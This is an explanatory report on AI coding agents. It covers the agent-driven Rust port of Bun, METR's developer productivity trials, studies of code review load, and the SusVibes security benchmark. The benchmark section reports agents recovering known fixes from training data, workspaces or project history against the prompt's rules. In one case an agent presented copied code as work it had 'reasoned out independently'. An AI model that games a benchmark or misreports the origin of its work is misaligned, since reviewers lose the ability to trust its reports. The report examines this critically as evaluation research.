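Both lines check that a result is what the programmer expected, but `insert_stale` also adds a file to the list that Bun's development server uses to update a page when the code changes. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so `insert_stale` always runs. Rust removes `debug_assert!` and everything inside it from release builds, the versions meant for users. Those builds of Bun therefore stopped adding the file, which broke live updates for some projects that use React, a popular library for building web pages.

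Debug builds still worked, so a test run on one would have passed. A reviewer comparing the two lines could easily have accepted the translation too, because it is almost word for word. To find the fault, the reviewer had to know how each language treats the expression and notice that it had a side effect.

### What Sumner read and decided

Sumner read the porting guide and the table of lifetimes. For most of the 11 days he watched the workflows, read their output and looked for problems. When he found one, he usually had Claude change the instructions for the whole process instead of correcting the code by hand. He also checked whether the reviewing agents were catching differences between the Zig and the Rust. He says he read "a lot of the code" in both languages side by side, but gives no figure.

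One person can't have read most of the code. Reading a million lines in 11 eight-hour days would mean reading more than three lines a second, without breaks.

Before merging, Sumner confirmed that the tests were running and not being skipped, and he tried a number of commands on his own machine. He decided to merge the port but not release it yet, because he was confident enough to commit to Rust but not to give the port to every user. Sumner had also directed the agents that wrote the code he accepted, whereas the maintainers in METR's study of AI-written changes were independent and didn't know who had written the code they judged.

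### Security fixes after the merge

In mid-May the project fixed 36 security issues in one commit. The entry in a summary of Bun's commits, *Security hardening and resolver cleanup*, says they were reachable and spread across the runtime, the package manager, the parsers, and the network and database code. In one case, Bun could reuse an encrypted connection for a later request that required the server name to be checked, even though it had never checked the name for that connection.

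The summary doesn't separate flaws that the port introduced from flaws that were already in Bun. Tests from later rounds of security work give better evidence of where flaws came from. The pull request for round seven, *Hardening* (Sumner, 2026), merged on 28 May, contained 33 new tests that failed on the released version of Bun and passed with the fixes. That version was 1.3.14, the last one in Zig, which *Bun v1.3.14* (Sumner, 2026) had announced two weeks earlier, so the faults behind the tests were older than the port. Round nine, in a second pull request titled *Hardening* (Sumner, 2026), had 11 tests, most of which also failed on the Zig version, including one that made it crash and another that made it hang.

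Since the port copied Bun's logic closely, most of the 36 mid-May flaws were probably inherited as well, but nobody has published a test-by-test comparison for them. Some of the flaws in round seven were in C and C++ files, which the port did not translate. Others had nothing to do with memory. For example, a database client that asked for encryption could send its password even if the server refused to encrypt the connection, an error the Rust compiler would not have caught.

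By July, Bun had been through 11 rounds of review with Claude Code Security, Anthropic's dedicated tool for finding vulnerabilities. The pull requests show that people still had to judge the results. In round seven, the project reversed five proposed changes. One would have made database clients verify the server's certificate whenever a user asked for encryption. This stricter check would have changed a deliberate default that other JavaScript database clients share. Another would have made Bun reject certain web responses that existing frameworks rely on.

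In round nine, a Claude reviewer twice found no problems but asked for a human review instead of approving the change, because the change touched memory handling and other sensitive code in nine parts of Bun. Sumner twice sent back one part, the handling of repeated web headers, the second time with the comment "Still not correct." He objected to wasteful steps in the code, not to a security flaw, and the agent rewrote that part. The pull request doesn't show whether he or anyone else read the other eight parts as closely.

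It is also not always clear who wrote the comments in these records. In round seven, Sumner's account rejected a change. The same account then reported reversing it and asked whether Sumner would like a follow-up, so an agent probably wrote that reply. A developer's name on a comment is therefore weak evidence that the developer wrote it, or even read it.

The Rust code also contains many blocks marked `unsafe`, which allow operations that the compiler cannot check. In July, Sumner counted about 27,000 lines inside such blocks, under 4% of the roughly 780,000 total. Most of the blocks (78%) are a single line, often a call to a C library. The share of unsafe lines somewhat understates the risk, because a mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt memory that safe code uses elsewhere. But Zig had no such marking, so reviewers of the port at least know where to look. Sumner expects the number of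 unsafe lines to fall as the team rewrites the translated code in a more typical Rust style.

Bun has also added continuous fuzzing for all its parsers. When the fuzzer finds a bug, Claude writes a test that reproduces it and proposes a fix, which people review. By July the fuzzer had run 100 billion inputs through the parsers, leading to about 15 pull requests.

### Versions 1.4 and 1.4.1

Many people were using the Rust version of Bun before its official release. Claude Code switched to it on 17 June, and Sumner reports that Claude Code then started 10% faster on Linux and that hardly anyone noticed the change otherwise. In July, Willison checked for the switch by searching his own copy of Claude Code, where he found the unreleased version number 1.4.0 and the names of 563 Rust source files.

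The first stable release in Rust came on 20 August. According to *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), it fixed over 2,900 issues, passed 1,517 more of the tests for Node.js (the older JavaScript runtime that Bun aims to replace) and used up to 35% less memory. Not all of these improvements came from the port, because the release also contained months of other work, including a change to how Bun allocates memory.

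Sumner's own comparison gets closer to the effect of the language. Bundling the same small project 2,000 times took 6,745 MB of memory in the last Zig version and 609 MB in a preview of Bun 1.4. The team had tried to fix this memory leak in Zig but did not merge the fix because, without Rust's automatic clean-up, it was harder to be sure it was right.

The next release, 1.4.1, fixed another 202 issues. Bun's release notes label at least 14 of them as regressions in 1.4.0, which a very large test suite had not caught. Several affected everyday operations. Web requests with a timeout of four seconds or less could stop too early, and some Macs could not find servers on a company's private network. The notes don't attribute these faults to the port, and some may come from the new features in 1.4.

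Version 1.4.1 also corrected an insecure default. When a program set its own Host header, which names the site a request is for, Bun checked the server's certificate against that name instead of the address in the request. The Bun team advised anyone who takes the header from user input to upgrade. The team did not call this a regression in the release notes, and Node.js's `https` module behaves the same way, so the default may well be older than the port. If so, the AI reviewers either missed it in 11 rounds of security review or left it alone for compatibility.

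### The objection that nobody has read it all

Two days after the merge, Liu (2026) wrote that the choice between Zig and Rust mattered less than whether anyone could maintain model-written code that no person had reviewed. He imagines an engineer six months later looking for a bug that appears only under a particular load, in a program that nobody has fully understood. Passing tests would not help that engineer much. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, also objects to a million lines of unreviewed code and to the reliance on the test suite. Kelley created Zig, so he has a stake too. In *I've Given Up on Bun*, a developer who writes as Hulk in Public says the development process was reason enough to stop using Bun.

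In his July account, Sumner argues that anyone who understood the Zig code can understand the Rust because the port kept the same structure, though he doesn't claim that anyone read every line. He shows a function whose two versions match almost line by line, including the comments. The team had years of experience with the original, and a mechanical translation preserves much of the value of that experience.

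The Rust code's resemblance to the Zig is a good answer to the charge that nobody understands the program, but it helps less with finding mistakes. Most of the known regressions came from lines that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently, and a developer who reads the Rust from memory of the Zig is likely to miss those lines. The resemblance will also fade as the team rewrites the code. Within days of the merge, the team had already split up one of the large files carried over in the port.

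Liu's six months ended in mid-November. Bun's developers have found and fixed dozens of bugs in that time, so the code can evidently be debugged. But the team includes the person who ran the port, and it has ready access to Anthropic's models. A volunteer maintainer who inherited a similar program would be a better test of Liu's worry.

A commenter in the forum thread *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* argues that the $165,000 paid for only part of the job, because a conventional rewrite would have ended with code in a normal Rust style and Bun doesn't have that yet. The figure does stop at the merge, so it leaves out the security rounds, the regressions and the cleanup that Sumner still plans, all of which take tokens and people's time.

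### Could other projects do the same?

Gergely lists what a project would need: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will work. The test suite is probably the hardest to get. Few programs have over a million checks that don't depend on the language the program is written in, and a team without them would have to write them first or accept much weaker evidence that the new version works. Gergely also quotes the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who thought $165,000 was an "incredible deal" but added that Fable works best on focused tasks with a clear measure of success. Unlike a new product, a port has such a measure, because the new program should do what the old one does.

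The method also has models, rather than people, review the code, which is tempting for ordinary teams that already have more code than they can review. Bun's agents could use two reviewers for every change because the project had decided in advance what a correct result looked like. Without that standard, a reviewer told to assume the code is wrong may produce a long list of doubtful complaints that someone has to sort out.

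A team that wants to copy the method should also plan for the time after the merge. Bun's 11 days cover only the work up to the merge, and the first stable release in Rust came about three and a half months after the port began. The estimate that three engineers would have needed a year is Sumner's own, and his employer sells the coding agent he used.

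## METR's developer trials and the growing load of code review

Nobody rewrote Bun by hand for comparison, so the time its agents saved is only an estimate. METR has tried to measure such savings in randomised trials, where developers do some tasks with AI and others without. In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The models in that trial are long out of date, but its method is still useful, as is its finding that developers badly misjudged their own speed.

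### A coin flip for each task

The 16 developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each listed real tasks from their own project, such as bug fixes or new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it not allowed, and the average task took two hours.

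METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, so it could compare the same developer's work under both conditions. Developers had to define their tasks before this assignment, so it couldn't influence how they divided their work. Studies that count pull requests lack this protection, since a developer with AI might split the same work into more of them.

METR measured the change in time like this:

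```
change = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1
```

The measured time included any changes a developer made after review. In the raw averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but judging by the developers' forecasts, those tasks were slightly harder. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut that time by 20%, but METR estimated that AI had increased it by 19%. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists expecting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers 38%.

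### What slowed the developers down

METR labelled what developers were doing in screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the model, waiting for it and reviewing its output. Reviewing and cleaning up that output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the model's suggestions.

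Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the result and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the models were unreliable, and much of what a contributor needed to know was not written down. The trial was too small to test these explanations separately, but they suggest that the result might not apply to a new project or to a developer working on unfamiliar code.

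The trial also cannot show whether reasoning models helped or hurt, because METR randomised only whether developers could use AI, not which model they used or how much it reasoned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is not a reasoning model, and 3.7 Sonnet can work with or without extended reasoning. To isolate the effect of reasoning, METR would have had to randomise that setting while keeping the model and the harness the same.

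### Developers who would not work without AI

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported on a second trial that began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
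| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. METR (2026) sees a more serious problem with its figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they did not submit some tasks because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20 hours.

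A trial can miss a large time saving if developers don't submit the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, they take 16 hours either way and the trial finds no saving. Randomisation can't correct this because the developer chooses the tasks before they are randomly assigned.

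Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, the measured average time without AI would be too short. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

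METR concludes that its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI. It thinks AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

A blogger's reanalysis supports METR's explanation. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across all tasks and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Most of the tasks that developers held back were in this latter group. However, the reanalysis could use only submitted tasks, so it can't show how much larger the speed-up was on those held back.

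### METR's other ways of measuring

METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early that year, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive dashboard that is quick to build but matters little to the project.

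Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could check public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Another approach is to give everyone the same task. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Participants couldn't hold back tasks and didn't have to work without AI. But the pilot compared two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much time either saves compared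 with working by hand.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying AI's effect on research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate is about how fast models improve, which depends on much more than how quickly a developer finishes a task.

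### Is review now the bottleneck?

In most companies, code that a developer writes faster still has to wait for a reviewer. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Two-thirds said pull requests had grown, and 38% said reviews had slowed since their company adopted AI, compared with 25% who said reviews had sped up. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

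CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if companies think they have a review problem. The answers are also self-reports, which are weaker evidence than pull request records. METR's first trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI has made them faster or slower.

The largest set of records comes from Jellyfish, a company that sells engineering analytics. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), two Harvard economists used these records to compare how firms changed after adopting coding agents with changes at firms that adopted them at other times or not at all. In the August version, which covers 718 firms, agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%. The number of tasks recorded as finished in the firms' planning software did not rise significantly, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%.

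The economists updated the paper in November with data up to August 2026, and Woodruff (2026) reports the new figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Pull requests rose by 36% and finished tasks by 14%, though the rise in finished tasks was of borderline statistical significance. The time from submission to approval rose by 56%. Changes waited 60% longer for a reviewer to start, and reviews took 59% longer. The economists estimate that firms now spend 23% less labour on writing code and 43% more on reviewing it.

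The records support the survey's main complaint. Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly, because the reviewer already knew the code in 83% of cases, and new staff take time to learn it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Across three generations of AI tools, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Their explanation is that each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and that a lot of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at 0.25. If code and human effort have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the relationship is:

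```
output = (0.5 × code^(−3) + 0.5 × effort^(−3))^(−1/3)
```

With code and effort both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code can't raise it above 1.26. To raise output further, people have to do more at the later stages, or software has to take over some of that work. Those stages include release preparation as well as review, so review may not account for the whole gap.

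### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company provided the data but took no part in the analysis.

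It took ten months to get close to the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more, reaching about 1.5 times the earlier level. Developers chose when to start and how much to use AI, so the exact effect is uncertain. The gains were largest in newer projects and very small in old ones. This fits METR's first trial, where the projects were ten years old on average.

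The number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting. At the Jellyfish firms, by contrast, comments per change rose by 39%. The company's target may explain some of the difference, since it rewarded merged pull requests and gave everyone a reason to approve them quickly.

Short approvals are also common in open-source projects. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) examined 77,949 merged pull requests and found that 62% of approvals contained no words. In the same projects, that share had risen by 8.5 percentage points since 2022. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes developers on the changes they approve, so it has an interest in the result. A reviewer who approves without comment may also have read the change carefully and had nothing to add.

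The evidence on how much pull requests have grown is mixed. Reviewsaur found that the typical pull request grew from 85 lines in 2022 to 124 in 2026, and He and colleagues also found larger changes. At the Jellyfish firms, though, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23% in the August figures, which implies that the average pull request grew by only about 6%. Size was therefore not the main reason those firms' reviewers took longer. Chen and Stratton point to code quality, since a larger share of changes needed revision.

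### Do more defects get through?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the rates at which developers reversed or later had to fix merged changes stayed flat. Woodruff reports no significant change in bug reports per developer at the Jellyfish firms either. After reading the paper, he withdrew his claim that teams would approve code without reading it and ship more faults. In his view, reviewers take longer because they are catching the extra faults before release.

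Data from Faros AI, another analytics vendor, looks worse. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request both grew several times faster than output across Faros's 22,000 developers. Developers shipping more code could explain the rise in bugs per developer, but not the rise in incidents per pull request. According to *Agentic Code Review*, the data tracks teams as they moved from low to high AI use, so other changes in those teams could have contributed. Incidents in running software also differ from bug reports, and the Jellyfish data doesn't include incidents.

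None of these measures would reliably detect new vulnerabilities, because a flaw like the one in the online shop's search page gives nobody a reason to revert the change or report a bug until someone exploits it. Flat defect rates are therefore weak evidence that AI-written code is secure.

### Agents that review their own code

In the LeadDev survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. But 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, and 74% said a person usually or always checks what an AI reviewer flags.

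A manual review can still be shallow. When asked how well they understand the code, 58% of respondents said they understand its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes the tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

An agent that checks its own work may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. Paul Nashawaty, an industry analyst whom Kerner interviewed, accepts AI review but would not let the agent that wrote the code be the final check on it. The survey figure doesn't show how many organisations separate writing from review as Bun did, by having reviewers work in fresh sessions without the author's reasoning.

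It is also unclear how much work AI reviewers save. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers at a large software company. According to an AI-generated summary in Pipeline Mag, *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), users of AI review thought it made their reviews faster and better, but they had as much trouble keeping up with pull requests as developers who didn't use it. This is only an association, and the developers with the most to review may also be the most likely to use the tools.

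AI reviewers also produce comments that someone has to deal with. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that AI reviewers made 88,011 code suggestions in the pull requests it analysed, more than three times as many as human reviewers did.

Some companies reserve human review for the riskiest changes. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review, while changes to payments or access rules should go to an engineer who owns that area. This approach depends on sorting changes correctly, and 68% of the survey's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which ones need closer attention.

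Authors can also make a change easier to review before they submit it. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with review experience. Respondents objected to changes that arrived without an explanation, evidence of testing or a person who took responsibility for them, but they did not reject changes simply because AI had written them. Rahman and colleagues call this problem "reviewability debt", because the reviewer has to do the work that the author skipped.

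## SusVibes: code that works but is not secure

Bug reports and reverted changes rarely reveal a new vulnerability, so measuring the security of AI-written code requires tests designed for that purpose. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang et al., ICML 2026) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 coding tasks with such tests. In vibe coding, a user describes a feature in plain language and accepts an agent's code with little review. The best agent in the study produced working code for more than half of the tasks, but about four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable.

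### From a fixed vulnerability to a feature request

Each task starts from a real commit that fixed a vulnerability in an open-source Python project. One such commit comes from Django, a framework for building websites, whose function `verify_password()` checks a password against the stored record. This check is deliberately slow, but the vulnerable version skipped the slow step when an account had no usable password, and the quicker reply could reveal which usernames existed. The fix made the function take about the same time in every case.

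To turn a fix into a task, Zhao and colleagues start from the version of the project just before the fix. An AI agent deletes the vulnerable function and enough surrounding code to remove a whole feature. A second agent writes a request for that feature in the style of a GitHub issue, under instructions not to mention security or explain how to build it. This agent works from the deleted vulnerable code, so it cannot reveal the fix. A third agent then checks that the request justifies every line of the fixed version. If any lines go beyond the request, the process starts again with a larger deletion.

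The agent being tested gets the request and the project with the feature missing. It can read, edit and run the code for up to 200 steps. The researchers remove the project's commit history because the agent could otherwise look there for the original code.

SusVibes started from about 20,000 records of vulnerability fixes, about 2,000 of them in Python. Only about 450 of those used a recent enough version of Python and included changes to the tests. The final 186 tasks come from 100 projects and cover 79 CWE types. The average project has 236,000 lines, and the average reference solution changes 175 of them, about 30 for the security fix.

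### Two sets of tests

The functional tests come from the version before the fix. The security tests are the ones the project's developers added with the fix. An average task has 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests. Zhao and colleagues ran both sets on three versions of each project and kept a task only if the results followed this pattern:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
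|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Vulnerable version | Pass | Fail |
| Fixed version | Pass | Pass |

The vulnerable version has to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, which confirms that the security tests catch a flaw the functional tests miss.

A security test can still be too closely tied to the original fix. For example, a test that requires a particular helper function will reject a safe solution that works another way. OpenAI found the same kind of fault in SWE-bench Verified.

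Five software engineering experts therefore reviewed the security tests for the 200 remaining tasks. They judged that 6.5% of the tests were tied to the original code. Another 44% checked the right property but might reject some unusual safe solutions. The experts rewrote the tests in both groups, and 186 tasks were left after a second round of checks.

### Four in five working solutions were vulnerable

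Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet produced the most working code in SWE-agent, an open-source research harness. It passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks and both sets of tests on 11.8%. The vulnerable share follows from those two figures:

```
secure share of working solutions     = 11.8 / 57.0  = 20.7%
vulnerable share of working solutions = 100% − 20.7% = 79.3%
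```

About 106 of the 186 solutions worked, and of those, about 22 were secure and 84 were vulnerable. Zhao and colleagues don't count the other 80 or so as secure, because code that does nothing useful can easily be safe.

In the Django task, Claude 4 Sonnet made the same mistake as the original developers. In simplified form, its code and the secure version were:

```
if password is None or not usable(stored):
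    return False              # the agent's version

if password is None or not usable(stored):
    take_the_usual_time()     # the secure version
    return False
```

Both versions reject the login, so both pass a functional test that checks only the answer. In another task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had to rebuild the code that restores a user's login session. Its version read the session's time limit and creation date but never compared them, so an expired session would still have worked.

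The highest secure score in the paper was 12.9%, for Gemini 3 Pro in SWE-agent, where it produced twice as many working solutions as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the tasks that all four models solved, Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, at 21.4% against 30.4% averaged over the three harnesses. Secure scores also varied with the harness. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 5.9% in Claude Code, half its score in SWE-agent.

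Changes across several files were especially hard. In 33 of the tasks, the reference solution edits more than two files. On those tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent produced ten working solutions, but only one was secure.

### Do reminders and hints help?

The feature requests did not mention security, but the prompt in the main runs included a general reminder to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. The 79.3% figure comes from runs with this reminder.

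Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger instructions with Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. In one, they gave the agent a list of all the CWE types in the benchmark, and it had to pick the relevant ones before writing any code. In the other, they told it which type the task involved.

| Instruction | Working | Working and secure | Vulnerable share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79.3% |
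| Agent picks the CWE types | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71.0% |
| Researchers give the CWE type | 55.4% | 15.1% | 72.7% |

Each instruction added only five or six secure solutions. With one attempt per task, some of that gain could be due to chance. When the agent picked the types itself, it also produced 13 fewer working solutions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it concentrated on security and neglected some of what the feature had to do.

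That may still be a good trade. The number of working but vulnerable solutions fell from 84 to 66 when the agent picked the types, and to 75 when the researchers gave them. A developer will usually notice a feature that fails its tests but may ship one that is vulnerable.

The agent was not very good at picking weakness types. It chose about seven per task, although most tasks have only one. It still missed the right type in roughly a third of the cases where its solution was secure, and more often where it was not. Even when it knew the type, most of its working solutions were vulnerable. An agent that knows the name of a weakness still has to work out where in 236,000 lines it could arise. The researchers kept their prompts simple on purpose, so more detailed guidance might work better.

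### Scores from late 2026

The models tested in the paper are now old. Endor Labs, a company that sells software security tools, runs newer ones on SusVibes tasks and publishes the scores in a table called the Agent Security League, on a page titled *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The company benefits if customers worry about AI-written code, and the page advertises its product for securing coding agents. Endor Labs also partners with OpenAI, whose models it ranks, and has announced a partnership with SpaceXSI on Grok Build, a coding tool.

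Endor Labs' league uses an earlier set of 200 tasks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the ICML paper. When the firm ran Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, the secure score was 7.8%, compared with 11.8% in the paper. The firm's description of the benchmark also quotes older results from the preprint, where the same model and agent scored 61% for working code and 10.5% for secure code.

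These are some of its 2026 results:

| Model | Harness | Working | Working and secure | Solutions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April) | Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 0 |
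| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Claude Code | 64.8% | 36.9% | 63 |

The last column counts solutions the firm discarded because it concluded that the agent had recovered the known fix. The September figures come from Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, and the newest come from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. Fable 5.2 matched its predecessor on security, cost 72% less, and took a median of 1.9 minutes per task instead of 7.2.

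Secure scores have risen a lot since the spring, but most working solutions from the September models were still vulnerable. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, counts 156 working solutions from Fable 5.1, of which 67 were secure, so 57% were vulnerable. (The firm later lowered the model's secure score from 37.4% to 36.9%, a difference of one task.) Haynes calls the rise in the share of working solutions that were secure, from about 30% to 42%, a step change, but his table puts the earlier Opus 5 at 43.9%. Fable 5.1 had a higher secure score than Opus 5 because more of its solutions worked.

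*Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes an impressive success on a task involving Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices. The original code served its error log as an ordinary file, so anyone on the network could read it without logging in. Fable 5.1 read the code for logins and for serving files, concluded that files served this way bypass the login check, and wrote a version that requires a login. The feature request did not include an instruction to look for this problem.

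In another task, from Vyper, a compiler for blockchain programs, the secure and insecure versions differ only in the order of two steps. The secure version copies an array's contents before it records the array's new length. Haynes reports that if these steps are reversed, every functional test in the project still passes, but a program can write outside the array. Fable 5.1 got the order right.

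Harnesses still make a large difference, so a score in the league reflects both the model and the harness. *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) reported a secure score of 19.0% for the model of that name in Claude Code. A week later, *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reported 29% for the same model in Cursor.

Haynes also estimates the cost of reviewing the solutions. Finding out which 67 of the 156 are secure requires checking them all. At half an hour each and $100 an hour, that would cost $7,800, compared with $672 to run the model. The half hour is his assumption, and his employer sells tools that automate such checks, but the estimate is consistent with evidence from other companies that review has become a larger share of the work.

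### Fixes that agents recovered

The tasks come from public projects, so the answers are public too. Endor Labs' prompt forbids agents from recovering an existing fix by searching the project's history or the web, or by any other means. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 in Cursor appeared to set a new security record of 24.7%. After checking individual solutions, Compagna (2026) lowered that score to 20.7% in *Recall, not reasoning*. The same model's score in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%.

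The audit covered 17 pairings of model and harness. It confirmed 182 cases in which an agent had recovered a known fix, about 5% of all attempts. In 137 of these cases the fix came from training data, and in six it came from copies of the fixed code already in the agent's workspace. The other 39 involved project histories or the web, and 35 of them occurred with two pairings, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6.

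One of the six workspace cases involved Mako, a Python library for page templates. Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, searched a folder used for testing and found an installed copy of Mako that already contained the fix. The agent printed the relevant function and wrote that the copy "confirms the implementation I'd reasoned out independently". It then reproduced the function character for character, including a comment citing a numbered issue. Compagna found no earlier draft or hypothesis for the copy to confirm. The model may have thought of the same approach without recording it, but a reviewer who trusted its explanation would have believed that the code was the agent's own work.

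The cases from training data are harder to judge. In a task from Plone, a system for managing websites, the model reproduced comments from the original fix that did not appear in the request. Elsewhere, agents' code included the CVE numbers of vulnerabilities they had not been told about. Long identical comments are strong evidence of recall. A model that recalls only the idea behind a fix and writes its own code leaves much less evidence, so the audit may have missed some cases. A language model also makes the final decision on each suspicious solution, and it can wrongly flag or wrongly clear one.

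Endor Labs calls all of this cheating, though Compagna accepts that using what one remembers is fine in ordinary work. A model may not be able to detect when it is recalling a fix, and a prompt can't remove that fix from its training. But recall makes the score a poor guide to how the model will do on code it has never seen, such as a company's private program.

Removing the recalled fixes also moves Opus 5 from ahead of Fable 5.1 to behind it. Opus 5 had a secure score of 46.4% with those fixes included, compared with 41.3% for Fable 5.1. Compagna puts Opus 5's score at 32.4% without them.

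The adjusted scores may be too low, however, because the firm counts each removed solution as a failure, even though the model might have solved the task without remembering the answer. This matters most for Fable 5.2. The percentages imply that the league scores 179 tasks, and removing 63 would leave 116, or 64.8%, which is exactly Fable 5.2's score for working code. The fall from Fable 5.1's 87.2% may therefore come entirely from the removals.

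### How fair is the test?

SusVibes includes only tasks where the original human developer wrote vulnerable code that fails the security tests, so those developers would score 0% on security. The benchmark therefore can't show that agents write less secure code than people do. Giving other developers the same tasks and the same reminder would have given a proper comparison, but Zhao and colleagues did not do this.

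For the same reason, 79.3% is not an estimate of how much AI-written code is vulnerable in general. Every task is a feature where someone had already made a security mistake that mattered enough to fix. Many everyday changes, such as rewording a menu, offer far fewer opportunities for such mistakes.

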